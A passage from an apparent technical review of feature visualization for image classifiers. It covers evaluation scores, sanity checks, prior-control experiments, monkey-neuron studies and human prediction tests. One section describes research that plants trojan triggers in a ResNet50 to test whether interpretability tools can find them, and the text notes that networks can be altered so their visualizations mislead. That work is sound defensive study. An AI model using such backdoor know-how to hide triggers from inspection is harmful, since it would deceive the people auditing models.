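Neither formula contains the unit. To see what follows, suppose the classifier's late layer had only two numbers, the amount of mower and the amount of grass. In photographs of lawn mowers their means are 1 and 0.8, each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. (The numbers are again invented.) The unit under study responds only to mowers. The three sets of images below have the same mean activation:

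| Set of images | FID from mower photographs |
|---|---|
| Random mower photographs | 0 |
| Images that vary in the same way, with mower at 1 and grass at 0 on average | 0.64 |
| A single image with mower at 1 and grass at 0.8, repeated | 2 |

Removing the grass makes the score worse, although the unit does not respond to grass. A generator that drew random pictures of mowers without using the unit would get a perfect score. The repeated image scores worst because it has no variety, even though its content matches the average of the photographs. FID therefore gives better scores to methods that reproduce whatever usually appears in photographs, as methods with a strong prior do.

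### MACO's three scores

In 2023 Fel and colleagues proposed three scores for visualizations of class outputs:

- Plausibility is the distance from a visualization to photographs of its class, measured in intermediate layers of a network. Lower is better.
- FID compares the visualizations with photographs from ImageNet's validation set, using Inception v3.
- Transferability is the percentage of visualizations that other trained classifiers assign to the intended class.

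The evaluation compared MACO with two baselines, ascent in Fourier coordinates and CBR, which optimizes pixels directly. It used 500 images from each method for two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and for the convolutional network ResNetV2. Both baselines used ten random transformations, while MACO used two. The transferability figures below are averages over six classifiers.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
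|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | CBR | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| | CBR | 247.1 | 268.6 | 346.4 |
| Transferability | MACO | 80.8 | 64.0 | 91.3 |
| | Fourier | 39.7 | 40.0 | 37.7 |

MACO did best throughout, but the size of its advantage depended on the score. On ResNetV2, its FID was only 2 percent lower than the Fourier method's, but the other classifiers recognized 91 percent of its images, compared with 38 percent of the Fourier method's. MACO had both its worst FID and its best transferability on ResNetV2.

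Fel and colleagues left generators out of the comparison because a learned prior would inevitably improve FID and plausibility by forcing the images to look natural. The same objection applies to MACO to a lesser degree, because its magnitudes come from ImageNet photographs and both scores measure closeness to such photographs.

The transferability result is better evidence because MACO's starting images only look like clouds, so whatever the other classifiers recognized must have come from the ascent. A high score also rules out patterns that work only on one network's weights, but not texture that people don't notice and many networks learn from the same photographs. If the visualized network relied on a quirk that the other six lacked, an accurate image of the quirk would score badly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images of spurious features might do worse on their scores, and that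 realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

A further test on FlexiViT removed parts of MACO one after another. Without random crops and added noise, the average class score more than doubled, but realism declined, with FID worsening from 208.1 to 324.5. The full method's plausibility score was 572 in this test and 1,473 in the main comparison, for the same network, so such scores are comparable only within one experiment.

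### VITAL's scores and what they depend on

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on five networks. They recorded how often the visualized network assigned an image to the right class. They also had CLIP classify the images by comparing each one with descriptions of every class, averaged over 80 phrasings. The table shows both results as percentages.

| Classifier | Images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet121 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
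|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network | MACO | 29.4 | 66.1 | 9.2 | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| | Fourier | 21.3 | 60.1 | 15.5 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| | VITAL | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 89.6 |
| CLIP | MACO | 12.9 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| | Fourier | 6.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| | VITAL | 66.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| | Photographs | 69.1 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

The low figures for MACO are surprising, since it maximizes the class output directly, but a high raw score for one class doesn't prevent a higher score for another. ResNet50 labeled MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. ResNet50 recognized only 29 percent of the MACO images made for it, whereas in the 2023 benchmark six other classifiers recognized 91 percent of those made for ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks and image sizes, and the settings evidently matter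 a great deal. When Görgün and colleagues increased MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29.4 to 2.1 percent, although they found the larger images easier to read.

For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized VITAL's images more often than photographs. This suggests that the images contain many features typical of their class and little else, which makes them good illustrations of the class. The result is weak evidence about the output unit, because VITAL's standard objective for class images does not involve that unit. If the output weights were scrambled, CLIP would recognize the images just as well, and only the visualized network's accuracy on them would fall.

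VITAL's FID scores need care too. According to the paper's text, they use features from ResNet50, but the values in the main comparison match those that the appendix lists for each visualized network's own features. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Method | ConvNeXt, own features | ConvNeXt, ResNet50 features | ViT-L-32, own features | ViT-L-32, ResNet50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 62.6 | 369.6 | 2,318.9 | 280.8 |
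| Fourier | 59.6 | 453.9 | 1,983.1 | 331.9 |
| VITAL | 3.9 | 88.6 | 147.3 | 174.3 |

VITAL scores far better than MACO and the Fourier method either way, but the order of the other two changes. Scores based on a network's own features are not comparable between networks, because layers differ in scale. VITAL also adjusts its images to match activations in the visualized network, so a low FID in that network's features partly confirms that the optimization worked.

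A low FID of this kind doesn't guarantee that other networks can recognize the images. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, had a lower FID than VITAL on DenseNet121 (0.20 against 0.27), but CLIP recognized only 10 percent of its images. With ResNet50 features, VITAL had the lower FID (79.4 against 93.3).

One experiment in the paper can double as a test of the scores, because the flaw in the images is known in advance. Görgün and colleagues added photographs from outside the class to VITAL's references on ResNet50:

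| Outside photographs added | Accuracy on ResNet50 | FID | Recognition by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 113.3 | 47.3 |

The contamination did not affect accuracy, but it did affect the FID and CLIP scores. However, the added photographs were atypical of the class. Neither score would be likely to detect a typical addition, such as grass in an image of a mower.

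FID can also improve when a method uses fewer reference photographs. With five per class instead of 50, VITAL's FID was better (40.3 against 58.8), but CLIP recognized fewer of the images (57.6 percent against 66.6). Averages over five photographs probably keep more of their individual variety, which lowers FID even if that variety is unrelated to the unit.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

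In a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a sanity check for visualizations based on the network's internal processing. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units in the layers before the "cat" output. If a visualization of that output explains how the network processes cats, it should activate those units too.

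For each layer, the check works as follows:

1. Run a visualization and a photograph of the same class through the network, and record all the layer's activations for both.
2. Compute their rank correlation (Spearman), which is 1 if the activations come in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Average this over many pairs to get $\rho_{\text{vis}}$.
3. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one class, which gives $\rho_{\text{same}}$, and for pairs from different classes, which gives $\rho_{\text{diff}}$.
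4. Compute the normalized similarity:

$$n = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other. At 0, it resembles them no more than photographs of an unrelated class do.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to GoogLeNet, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. The network has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing all the photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample. They used every fifth pair for visualizations, which gives at most 1,000 pairs per layer.

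Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the normalized similarity was close to 0. In these layers, the activations from a visualization of "cat" were no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than the activations from a photograph of an airplane or a pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third. Some of that rise is unavoidable because the search strongly activates an output at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same overall result.

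After a reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they differ from the training photographs, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the failure, although visualizations may differ from ImageNet even more than NINCO does.

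The result is good evidence that this method produces unnatural processing in GoogLeNet. Geirhos and colleagues conclude more broadly that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, and recommend using it to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them. They tested only one method on one network and note that other networks might give different results.

The check is also less reliable in early layers, where activations depend little on class. If $\rho_{\text{same}}$ and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ differ by only 0.02, an error of 0.005 in $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ changes the normalized similarity by 0.25. To limit such effects, Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve over seven layers.

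More fundamentally, the correlation covers every activation in a layer, including those that have no influence on the visualized unit. Suppose a layer has five channels, and a photograph of a mower on a lawn activates them in the order mower, grass, sky, fur, water, from strongest to weakest. An image that activates them in the same order has a rank correlation of 1 with the photograph. Removing the grass from the image, so that its channel becomes the least active, lowers the correlation to 0.4. If the unit ignores grass, the image without grass is more informative but scores lower.

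Geirhos and colleagues point out that natural exemplars always pass the check, because they are photographs and the network processes them as photographs. But they can't show which parts of the image the unit responds to, and neither can a realistic synthetic image. In an example from the paper, a unit responds only to grass, but all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A visualization that showed convincing cows on grass would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

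So the check can detect unnatural processing but not content that a prior has added. A stronger prior should even improve the result. Accentuated photographs would score above 1 based on the correlations that Hamblin and colleagues reported in 2024, although most of their visible content came from the starting photograph.

### What follows from knowing a unit's maximum

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization could guarantee anything about a unit's response to other images. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image, given as $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization shows the images that produce the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and gives both values. The viewer uses some rule to predict the activation on every other image. The error is the largest difference between the predicted and actual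 activations over all possible images.

Without looking at the images, a viewer could always predict the midpoint between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, with an error of at most half the range. The theorem states that no rule guarantees anything better. For every $f$ and every rule, there is a function $f'$ of the same type, with the same visualization, for which the error is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

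This holds for neural networks, networks that minimize the average error on some distribution of data, functions made of linear pieces and functions that never change direction. For convex functions, the guaranteed minimum error is a quarter of the range. In all these cases, the viewer can't even be sure whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The viewer can predict activations exactly for constant functions and for linear functions of a single number. If the function is known to change slowly enough, the viewer can at least tell which extreme is closer.

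The proof centers on two functions of one number. Both are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. One stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises, while the other reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. At $x = 0.5$ their activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

Linear units with two inputs can also be ambiguous. One counterexample from the proof, put in terms of mowers and grass, has two units. The first has activation $x_1$, the amount of mower, and the second has activation $1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is the amount of grass. For both units, the search could return a mower without grass as the maximum and grass without a mower as the minimum. But on a mower on grass, the first unit has its highest activation and the second has its lowest.

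The theorem is a strong argument against treating a visualization as a guarantee, but it covers the worst case over all possible images, including static, and the proof may use a data distribution constructed for the purpose. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how often such cases arise in networks trained on photographs is an open question, but they argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to produce. Networks can also be altered so that their visualizations are misleading while their behavior on photographs hardly changes.

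The theorem also assumes an unregularized search. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularization could make linear functions predictable. This agrees with the earlier linear calculation, in which L2 decay produces an image of the unit's weights. Adding more images does not solve the problem in general, because two functions can share their five highest points and still differ near them.

The theory implies that simpler units should be easier to understand. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues started the ascent from photographs for 84 GoogLeNet units and measured how much the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

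### What each measure can detect

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation relative to the natural maximum | A failed search; activations outside the range of photographs | Whether shapes or faint texture cause the activation; which visible elements contribute |
| FID and KID | Unnatural color, texture or lack of variety in a set of images | Images made without using the unit; typical backgrounds that the unit ignores |
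| Plausibility | A single image that is far from photographs of its class in the layers compared | Typical backgrounds that the unit ignores |
| Accuracy on the visualized network | Images that activate another class more | Adversarial patterns; content from unsuitable reference photographs |
| Transferability and recognition by CLIP | Patterns that work only on the visualized network | Typical content supplied by a prior; the difference between an artifact and a real quirk of the network |
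| Layer-by-layer similarity | Processing unlike that of photographs of the class | Typical content supplied by a prior; whether an unusual activation matters to the unit |

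## Control experiments that isolate the prior's contribution

An image can do well on all of these scores and still contain grass that only the prior supplied. To find out where the grass came from, we have to change one thing and see whether the grass changes. In the linear-Gaussian model, the optimal image is $Cw/\lambda$, the prior's covariance times the unit's weights, divided by $\lambda$. Because this is a product, we can't split the image into a part from the unit and a part from the prior. But we can change the unit and keep the prior, change the prior and keep the unit, or remove one element from the image and measure the unit's response.

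### Networks trained on altered photographs

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues kept their generator fixed and changed what the units had learned. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. To make the altered photographs, they cut images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for one network, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They then ran DGN-AM on the output units for both halves of the classes.

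Images generated for ordinary classes often showed coherent objects with realistic colors and sharp detail. Images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out detail, depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that structure, color and sharpness do not come exclusively from the prior. This limited conclusion is convincing, because a generator trained on ordinary photographs would be unlikely, on its own, to produce a bird with its quarters in the wrong places.

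However, the researchers judged the images only by eye and did not measure how much of each alteration survived. A generator that pulled the colors halfway back to normal would still have produced odd-looking pictures. The task also favored a clear result, because training a network to tell ordinary bramblings from cut-up ones pushes its outputs to respond to the arrangement of the parts. The generator might hide a subtler property that training emphasized less.

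The blurred images are the most ambiguous because a blurry image can mean either that the unit learned from blurred photographs or that it has not yet learned much. Nguyen and colleagues also visualized a network every 10,000 training steps, and the early images were blurry too.

None of the three alterations removes an object from its usual setting. Cutting up a photograph of a mower on a lawn leaves the lawn in the pieces, so the experiment can't show whether the generator adds grass. To test that, researchers could train one network on mowers on lawns and another on the same mowers against varied backgrounds. If the same generator drew grass for both networks, the grass in the second network's images would probably come from the generator.

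The images from different stages of training come closer to such a test. For the "swimming trunks" output, the images first showed people against a blue ocean, then gradually changed to show the clothing itself by about 300,000 steps. The generator was the same throughout, so it does not automatically add an ocean to swimming trunks. The early ocean more likely reflects a cue the network relied on at that stage. This is an informal observation about one unit, but the comparison is easy to repeat for any network with saved training checkpoints.

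Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the generator was copying training photographs. For each image in a sample, they looked for the closest training photograph of the same class, measuring closeness in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and found no sign of copying. But an image that isn't copied can still contain a background that the unit ignores.

### Changing the prior

The opposite experiment keeps the unit and changes the prior. In the mower example, a unit with weights $(1, 0)$ gives the image $(1, 0.8)$ under a prior that correlates mowers with grass at 0.8. Without the correlation, the image is $(1, 0)$, with no grass. If the unit also responded to grass, with weights $(1, 0.5)$, the image would be $(1.4, 1.3)$ with the correlation and $(1, 0.5)$ without it, so some grass would remain.

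Comparing two priors works only if they differ enough in the relevant correlation. If two outdoor priors correlate mowers and grass at 0.8 and 0.7, the first unit gives grass values of 0.8 and 0.7. A viewer who saw grass in both images might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to grass.

Zhou and colleagues made a drastic change of this kind. They replaced EnergyDPS's ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, and visualized features of DINOv3 again. The table compares the results with those from their main experiment:

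| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS, ImageNet prior | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, face prior | 0.479 | 6.74 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| MACO, as they implemented it | 0.423 | 4.49 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and make explanations worse. The QualiCLIP and NRQM scores are weak evidence for this because they measure visual quality. With a face model as the prior, QualiCLIP fell by 17 percent and NRQM by less than 1 percent, even though a face model is unsuitable for most features of a general vision network. Both scores stayed above those of the MACO baseline, which suggests that they depend more on how polished a diffusion model's images look than on how faithful the images are to the features.

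Another possible explanation is that guidance was strong enough to overcome the face prior, in which case the images could show the features reasonably well. Zhou and colleagues don't report activations for the face-prior run, so we can't tell from the scores whether this happened. Counting how often faces appear in the images for features unrelated to faces would be more informative.

Another comparison in the same paper shows how easily one can confuse the prior's effects with the unit's. For one DINOv3 neuron, MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS produced very different images, many of them only texture. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron mixes several concepts. The four photographs that activated it most were also varied, which supports this interpretation. But the three methods have different priors, so they could produce different images even for a neuron that responds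 to only one thing.

Their follow-up avoids this problem by using EnergyDPS throughout. They visualized 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse autoencoder features, and had GPT-5.4 rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. Neurons averaged 2.24 and features 2.90, and 28 percent of neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74 percent of features. Both groups used the same diffusion model, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But guidance may have worked better on the features, since Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the two groups reached comparable activations.

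### Two generators for the same visual neurons

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they use a generator to find what a biological neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, ran searches with two generators on the same macaque neurons. They recorded from three areas along the visual pathway: V1, where cortical processing of images begins; V4; and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), the highest of the three.

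The generators have very different priors. Wang and Ponce describe DeePSim as producing textures without coherent objects and BigGAN as producing photorealistic, object-like images. In each session they chose one unit, either a single neuron or a small group that the electrode could not separate, and proceeded as follows:

1. Each generator proposes a set of images.
2. The monkey views the images from both sets in random order, each for a tenth of a second.
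3. The unit's average firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after an image appears becomes that image's score.
4. A separate optimizer for each generator uses the scores to choose new codes, and the cycle repeats.

A living neuron provides no gradient, so the search relies on the scores alone. Wang and Ponce mixed the two sets of images, so changes in the recording or in the monkey's attention affected both searches alike. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the prior, because the optimizers also differed to suit their generators.

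*Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"*, the Kempner Institute's summary of the work, reports that DeePSim's textures matched early visual neurons well, while BigGAN's objects were a better match for higher areas such as PIT. So neither generator is a neutral choice for the whole visual system. BigGAN tends to generate an object even for a V1 neuron that responds only to an edge, and a researcher who used BigGAN alone might think the neuron responds to the object.

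Comparing the highest firing rates from the DeePSim and BigGAN searches can reveal what a prior excludes. If DeePSim's images activate a neuron much more than BigGAN's do, then BigGAN probably can't generate something the neuron responds to, or its optimizer failed to find it. Adjusting both searches to the same activation makes it easier to compare what the images contain, but it removes the difference in firing rates and hides how much optimization each method needed.

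DeePSim's reputation for textures is surprising, because the same work by Dosovitskiy and Brox supplied DGN-AM's generator, and Nguyen and colleagues got whole, centered objects from such a generator. The difference may come from which codes the search allows. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, another study of monkey neurons, used a generator trained on the same CaffeNet layer as DGN-AM's and notes that codes unlike those in training can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no object. DGN-AM clips the code, which makes such patterns less likely. The prior therefore includes the limits on the code as well as the generator's weights.

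### Planting a feature and looking for it

Nobody knows everything that activates a unit in an ordinary network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created known causes by training a ResNet50 to associate certain triggers with unrelated outputs. One of these associations, called trojans, made the network label photographs containing a fork as "cicada".

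Retraining the network on data with some altered or relabeled photographs planted twelve trojans in it. Four triggers were small patches pasted into the image, such as a smiley face. Four were styles that covered the whole image, such as the look of jellybeans, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as forks and donuts. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

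Planted triggers are useful for studying priors because the trigger and the class rarely occur together in nature. Suppose a fork is the planted trigger for the class "cicada". If a visualization of "cicada" contains a fork, the prior is unlikely to have added it. If the fork is missing, the prior may have suppressed a real cause of the model's prediction.

Casper and colleagues tried nine methods. For each, they made 100 visualizations per trojan, kept the ten that scored best on the objective, and asked 100 people to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people picked correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent expected from random guessing (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). If everyone who did not recognize the trigger guessed at random, people recognized it about 42 percent of the time.

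The clearest test of the prior compares two ways of maximizing the same class output, using the same software library. One optimizes the image's Fourier coefficients. The other optimizes the weights of a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. The Fourier version was among the worst methods and the CPPN version among the best. A CPPN tends to produce smooth, connected shapes even without being trained on photographs, and this tendency alone seems to have made the triggers much easier to recognize.

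Methods that searched BigGAN for a patch were also among the best. Pasting such a patch into other photographs should make the network misclassify them as the target class. Patches optimized directly in pixels, with a total variation penalty, ranked in the middle. So in this benchmark, stronger priors generally helped people find a real cause. No method succeeded with the style triggers, perhaps because people find a style harder to recognize than an object.

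The Fourier method may have failed for reasons other than its prior suppressing the triggers. The "cicada" output responds to ordinary cicadas as well as to forks, and filling an image with cicadas may be an easier way to raise it. The natural triggers were also fairly weak, since a fork in a photograph changed the label to "cicada" only 31 percent of the time. The patch-based methods have an advantage unrelated to the prior, because they look for something to add to a photograph of another class.

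In the 2024 competition, teams used new methods on the same network and also tried to guess four secret triggers. The "lawn mower" output, for example, had a spoon as its trigger. The table shows the guesses:

| Method | How it constrains the search | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Generation | Pixels, with weak penalties and random transformations | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
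| FEUD | Optimized patch, refined by a diffusion model | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | BigGAN, retrained to draw triggers | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| SNAFUE | Patches of real photographs | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| TextCAVs | Words only, no images | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |

Prototype Generation has the weakest prior of the methods that generate images, yet its team found three of the four triggers. SNAFUE, which has the strictest prior, did worst. These results don't fit a simple rule that stronger priors recover more triggers, but each team made only four guesses and could use any means, so skill and luck also matter. On the original twelve trojans, where members of the public judged the images, RFLA-Gen2 set a record.

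The two methods that found all four triggers also both compare the altered network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class output is to directions that represent words, and ranks the words by how much that sensitivity differs between the two networks. RFLA-Gen2 compares the networks' predictions. Several wrong guesses, such as boxing gloves for "punching bag" and a barrel for "drum", seem to be things an ordinary network would also associate with the class. Subtracting what an ordinary network does may therefore help as much as the choice of prior.

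Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, reached a related conclusion about the objective. Maximizing the class output tended to hide the triggers behind stronger natural features, so they replaced it with a similarity measure and added a term for variety. Even then, natural features remained prominent.

Tests with planted triggers can show that a method misses a real cause, but they do not penalize it for inventing one. If an image showed a fork on a dinner table, people could choose "fork" as easily as if it showed the fork alone, even if the table came from the generator. Casper and colleagues caution that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find.

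### Removing or replacing one element

To test whether an element contributes to the activation, one can replace it and measure again. With $x_{e \to r}$ for the image $x$ after a replacement $r$ takes the place of element $e$, the element's contribution is

$$\Delta_e = s(x) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[s(x_{e \to r})\big]$$

where the average is over several replacements. For a linear unit and a component reset to its average, this is simply $w_i x_i$. The mower image $(1, 0.8)$ then gives a contribution of 1 for the mower and 0 for the grass. The test can also reveal inhibition. In the earlier example of a one-number generator, the image contained grass at 0.16 although grass inhibited the unit. Removing it would raise the activation by 0.16.

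Averaging over replacements matters because every replacement adds something to the image. If the replacement is a gray rectangle, the unit may respond to its edges. Filling the gap with a generative model avoids those edges but reintroduces a learned prior. Removing one element at a time can also miss an element that matters when another can take its place. If a unit's activation is the larger of its responses to a tennis ball and to a court, and both responses are 8, removing either one leaves the activation at 8. Their contribution is visible only when both are removed.

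Occlusion, a removal method that covers one region of an image at a time, has done well in a test where the correct answer was known. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that matter to a network, on photographs containing patch triggers. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the trigger's true position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently on both networks tested. They add that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large features and combinations of features.

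MACO's transparency mask avoids removal. Adjusting the phases already requires calculating the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel. Fel and colleagues save these gradients at every step, average them over the whole ascent, and make regions with small averages transparent. For a linear unit, the gradient equals the weights at every step, so the mask would hide grass that the unit ignores, as long as the grass and the mower occupy different pixels.

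In a real network, a gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a feature, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Suppose the activation rises with the amount of mower up to 1 and then stays flat. In an image with mower at 2, the gradient is zero, but removing the mower lowers the activation by 1. Averaging the gradient over the ascent helps, because it was not zero earlier, but the mask then also includes regions that mattered only while the image still looked like clouds.

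In tests on FlexiViT, the average class score was 5.12 with the mask and 5.05 without it. The similar scores could mean that the hidden regions were irrelevant, or that the mask hid very little. The mask also made no significant difference to how well people predicted a network's responses. A stricter check would be to hide equally large regions chosen at random and see whether the score falls more.

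A related test replaces synthetic patches with natural ones, because a synthetic patch may cause an error through a pattern people don't notice, even when they recognize something in it. SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes patches from an optimized generator and searches 265,457 natural patches for those that the network represents most similarly. It then pastes the natural patches into photographs to see whether they cause the same error.

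The results depended on the classes. In one experiment, the patches were meant to make a ResNet-18 classify photographs of clothing as traffic-related objects. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. The natural patches lacked something that the synthetic ones had. It could be faint texture or an exaggeration of the visible content that no photograph matches, or SNAFUE may have picked poor natural counterparts.

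Between similar classes, 6.9 percent of natural patches succeeded at least half the time, compared with only 10.4 percent of control patches cut from the middle of photographs of the target class. The natural patches did fairly well relative to this control, so their visible content probably mattered in many of these cases.

Nguyen and colleagues similarly used a visualization to form a hypothesis that they tested on real inputs. They synthesized videos for a network that classifies human activities, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. This suggested that the network ignores the order of frames. They confirmed this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which hardly changed the network's classification.

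### A combined protocol

Each of these controls addresses limitations of the others, so it makes sense to combine them. The protocol below is an original proposal, not a published method, and nobody has tested it.

1. Use the average activation of the unit's natural exemplars as the target for every method.
2. Generate 100 images of the unit with each of at least two priors. The priors should differ in the associations under suspicion, such as the one between mowers and grass.
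3. With each prior, generate 100 images without guidance and 100 for other units chosen at random, each at its own target activation. The unguided images show what the prior draws by default, while those for random units also contain any artifacts of the guidance.
4. Ask people who don't know which images belong to which group to list the visible elements, and count how often each appears.
5. Replace each common element in several ways and record the fall in activation. Do the same with random regions of equal size.
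6. Replace the same elements in the natural exemplars, to check that they also drive the unit in photographs.

As an example, take the "lawn mower" output with the planted spoon trigger. Suppose that one diffusion prior comes from ImageNet and another from photographs of the insides of homes, and that the target activation is 10. All the numbers are invented. The percentages are the shares of images that contain each element:

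| Element | ImageNet prior, random units | ImageNet prior, this unit | Indoor prior, this unit | Fall in activation after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 39% | 40% | 2% | 0.1 |
| Grass | 22% | 88% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Mower | 1% | 96% | 55% | 7.5 |
| Spoon | 1% | 1% | 48% | 6.0 |

Replacing a random region lowers the activation by 0.3 on average, so neither sky nor grass has a detectable effect. Sky is about equally common for this unit and for random units, so that comparison is enough to attribute it to the prior. Grass is four times as common for this unit as for the others, a difference of 66 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the comparison alone would suggest that the unit responds to grass. Only the indoor prior and the replacement test show that grass accompanies the mower without affecting the unit.

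The spoon illustrates the opposite error, missing a cause. Someone who used only the ImageNet prior would find a real cause, the mower, and have no reason to look for another. Replacing elements of an image can't reveal a spoon that was never in it. The spoon appears under the indoor prior because that prior makes spoons likely and mowers unlikely. Kitchens are full of spoons, so one would still need to check that they are rare in the indoor prior's images for random units.

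The element counts depend on what people can see, so the protocol also needs a check for faint texture. One can slightly blur both the synthetic images and photographs that produce similar activations. If the activation falls from 10 to 4 for the synthetic images but only to 9 for the photographs, it depends much more on fine detail in the synthetic images. In that case, a small fall after replacing a visible object would be weak evidence of the object's role in photographs.

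Zhou and colleagues report that EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image, so generating 200 images of one unit takes a little over five hours on a single graphics processor. The unguided and random-unit images need generating only once for each prior and network. Identifying and replacing the elements would probably take more human work, so the full protocol is better suited to studying a few important units than to surveying thousands.

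## What people can predict from the images

Some studies ask people how clear a visualization is or how well it matches a description. Others show people visualizations of a unit and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to something new. Only the prediction task directly tests faithfulness, meaning whether a visualization shows what the unit responds to in natural images. For example, people will rate a sharp picture of a mower on a lawn as clear even if the unit ignores grass, but anyone who concludes from the picture that the unit responds to grass will wrongly predict that it responds to empty lawns.

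### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first prediction test for units inside a network. The researchers tested channels of GoogLeNet and made synthetic images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one of which gave a very low activation, and had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel. To guide them, the screen also showed nine images with very high activations on one side and nine with very low activations on the other. These guide images were either all synthetic or all photographs, and a control condition had none. After each answer, participants learned whether they were right.

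The first experiment tested ten people familiar with image networks on 45 channels. Borowski and colleagues had picked 36 of these at random and nine because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with natural exemplars. They were also more confident with natural exemplars and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any images, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

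A second experiment, with 80 channels, included 13 people with no background in the field and 10 experts, who did no better. With a single strongly activating image as a guide, accuracy was about 65 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for natural exemplars. With nine images, it rose to 72 and 91 percent. This supports Offert's advice to show many images, although the extra images helped more when they were natural exemplars.

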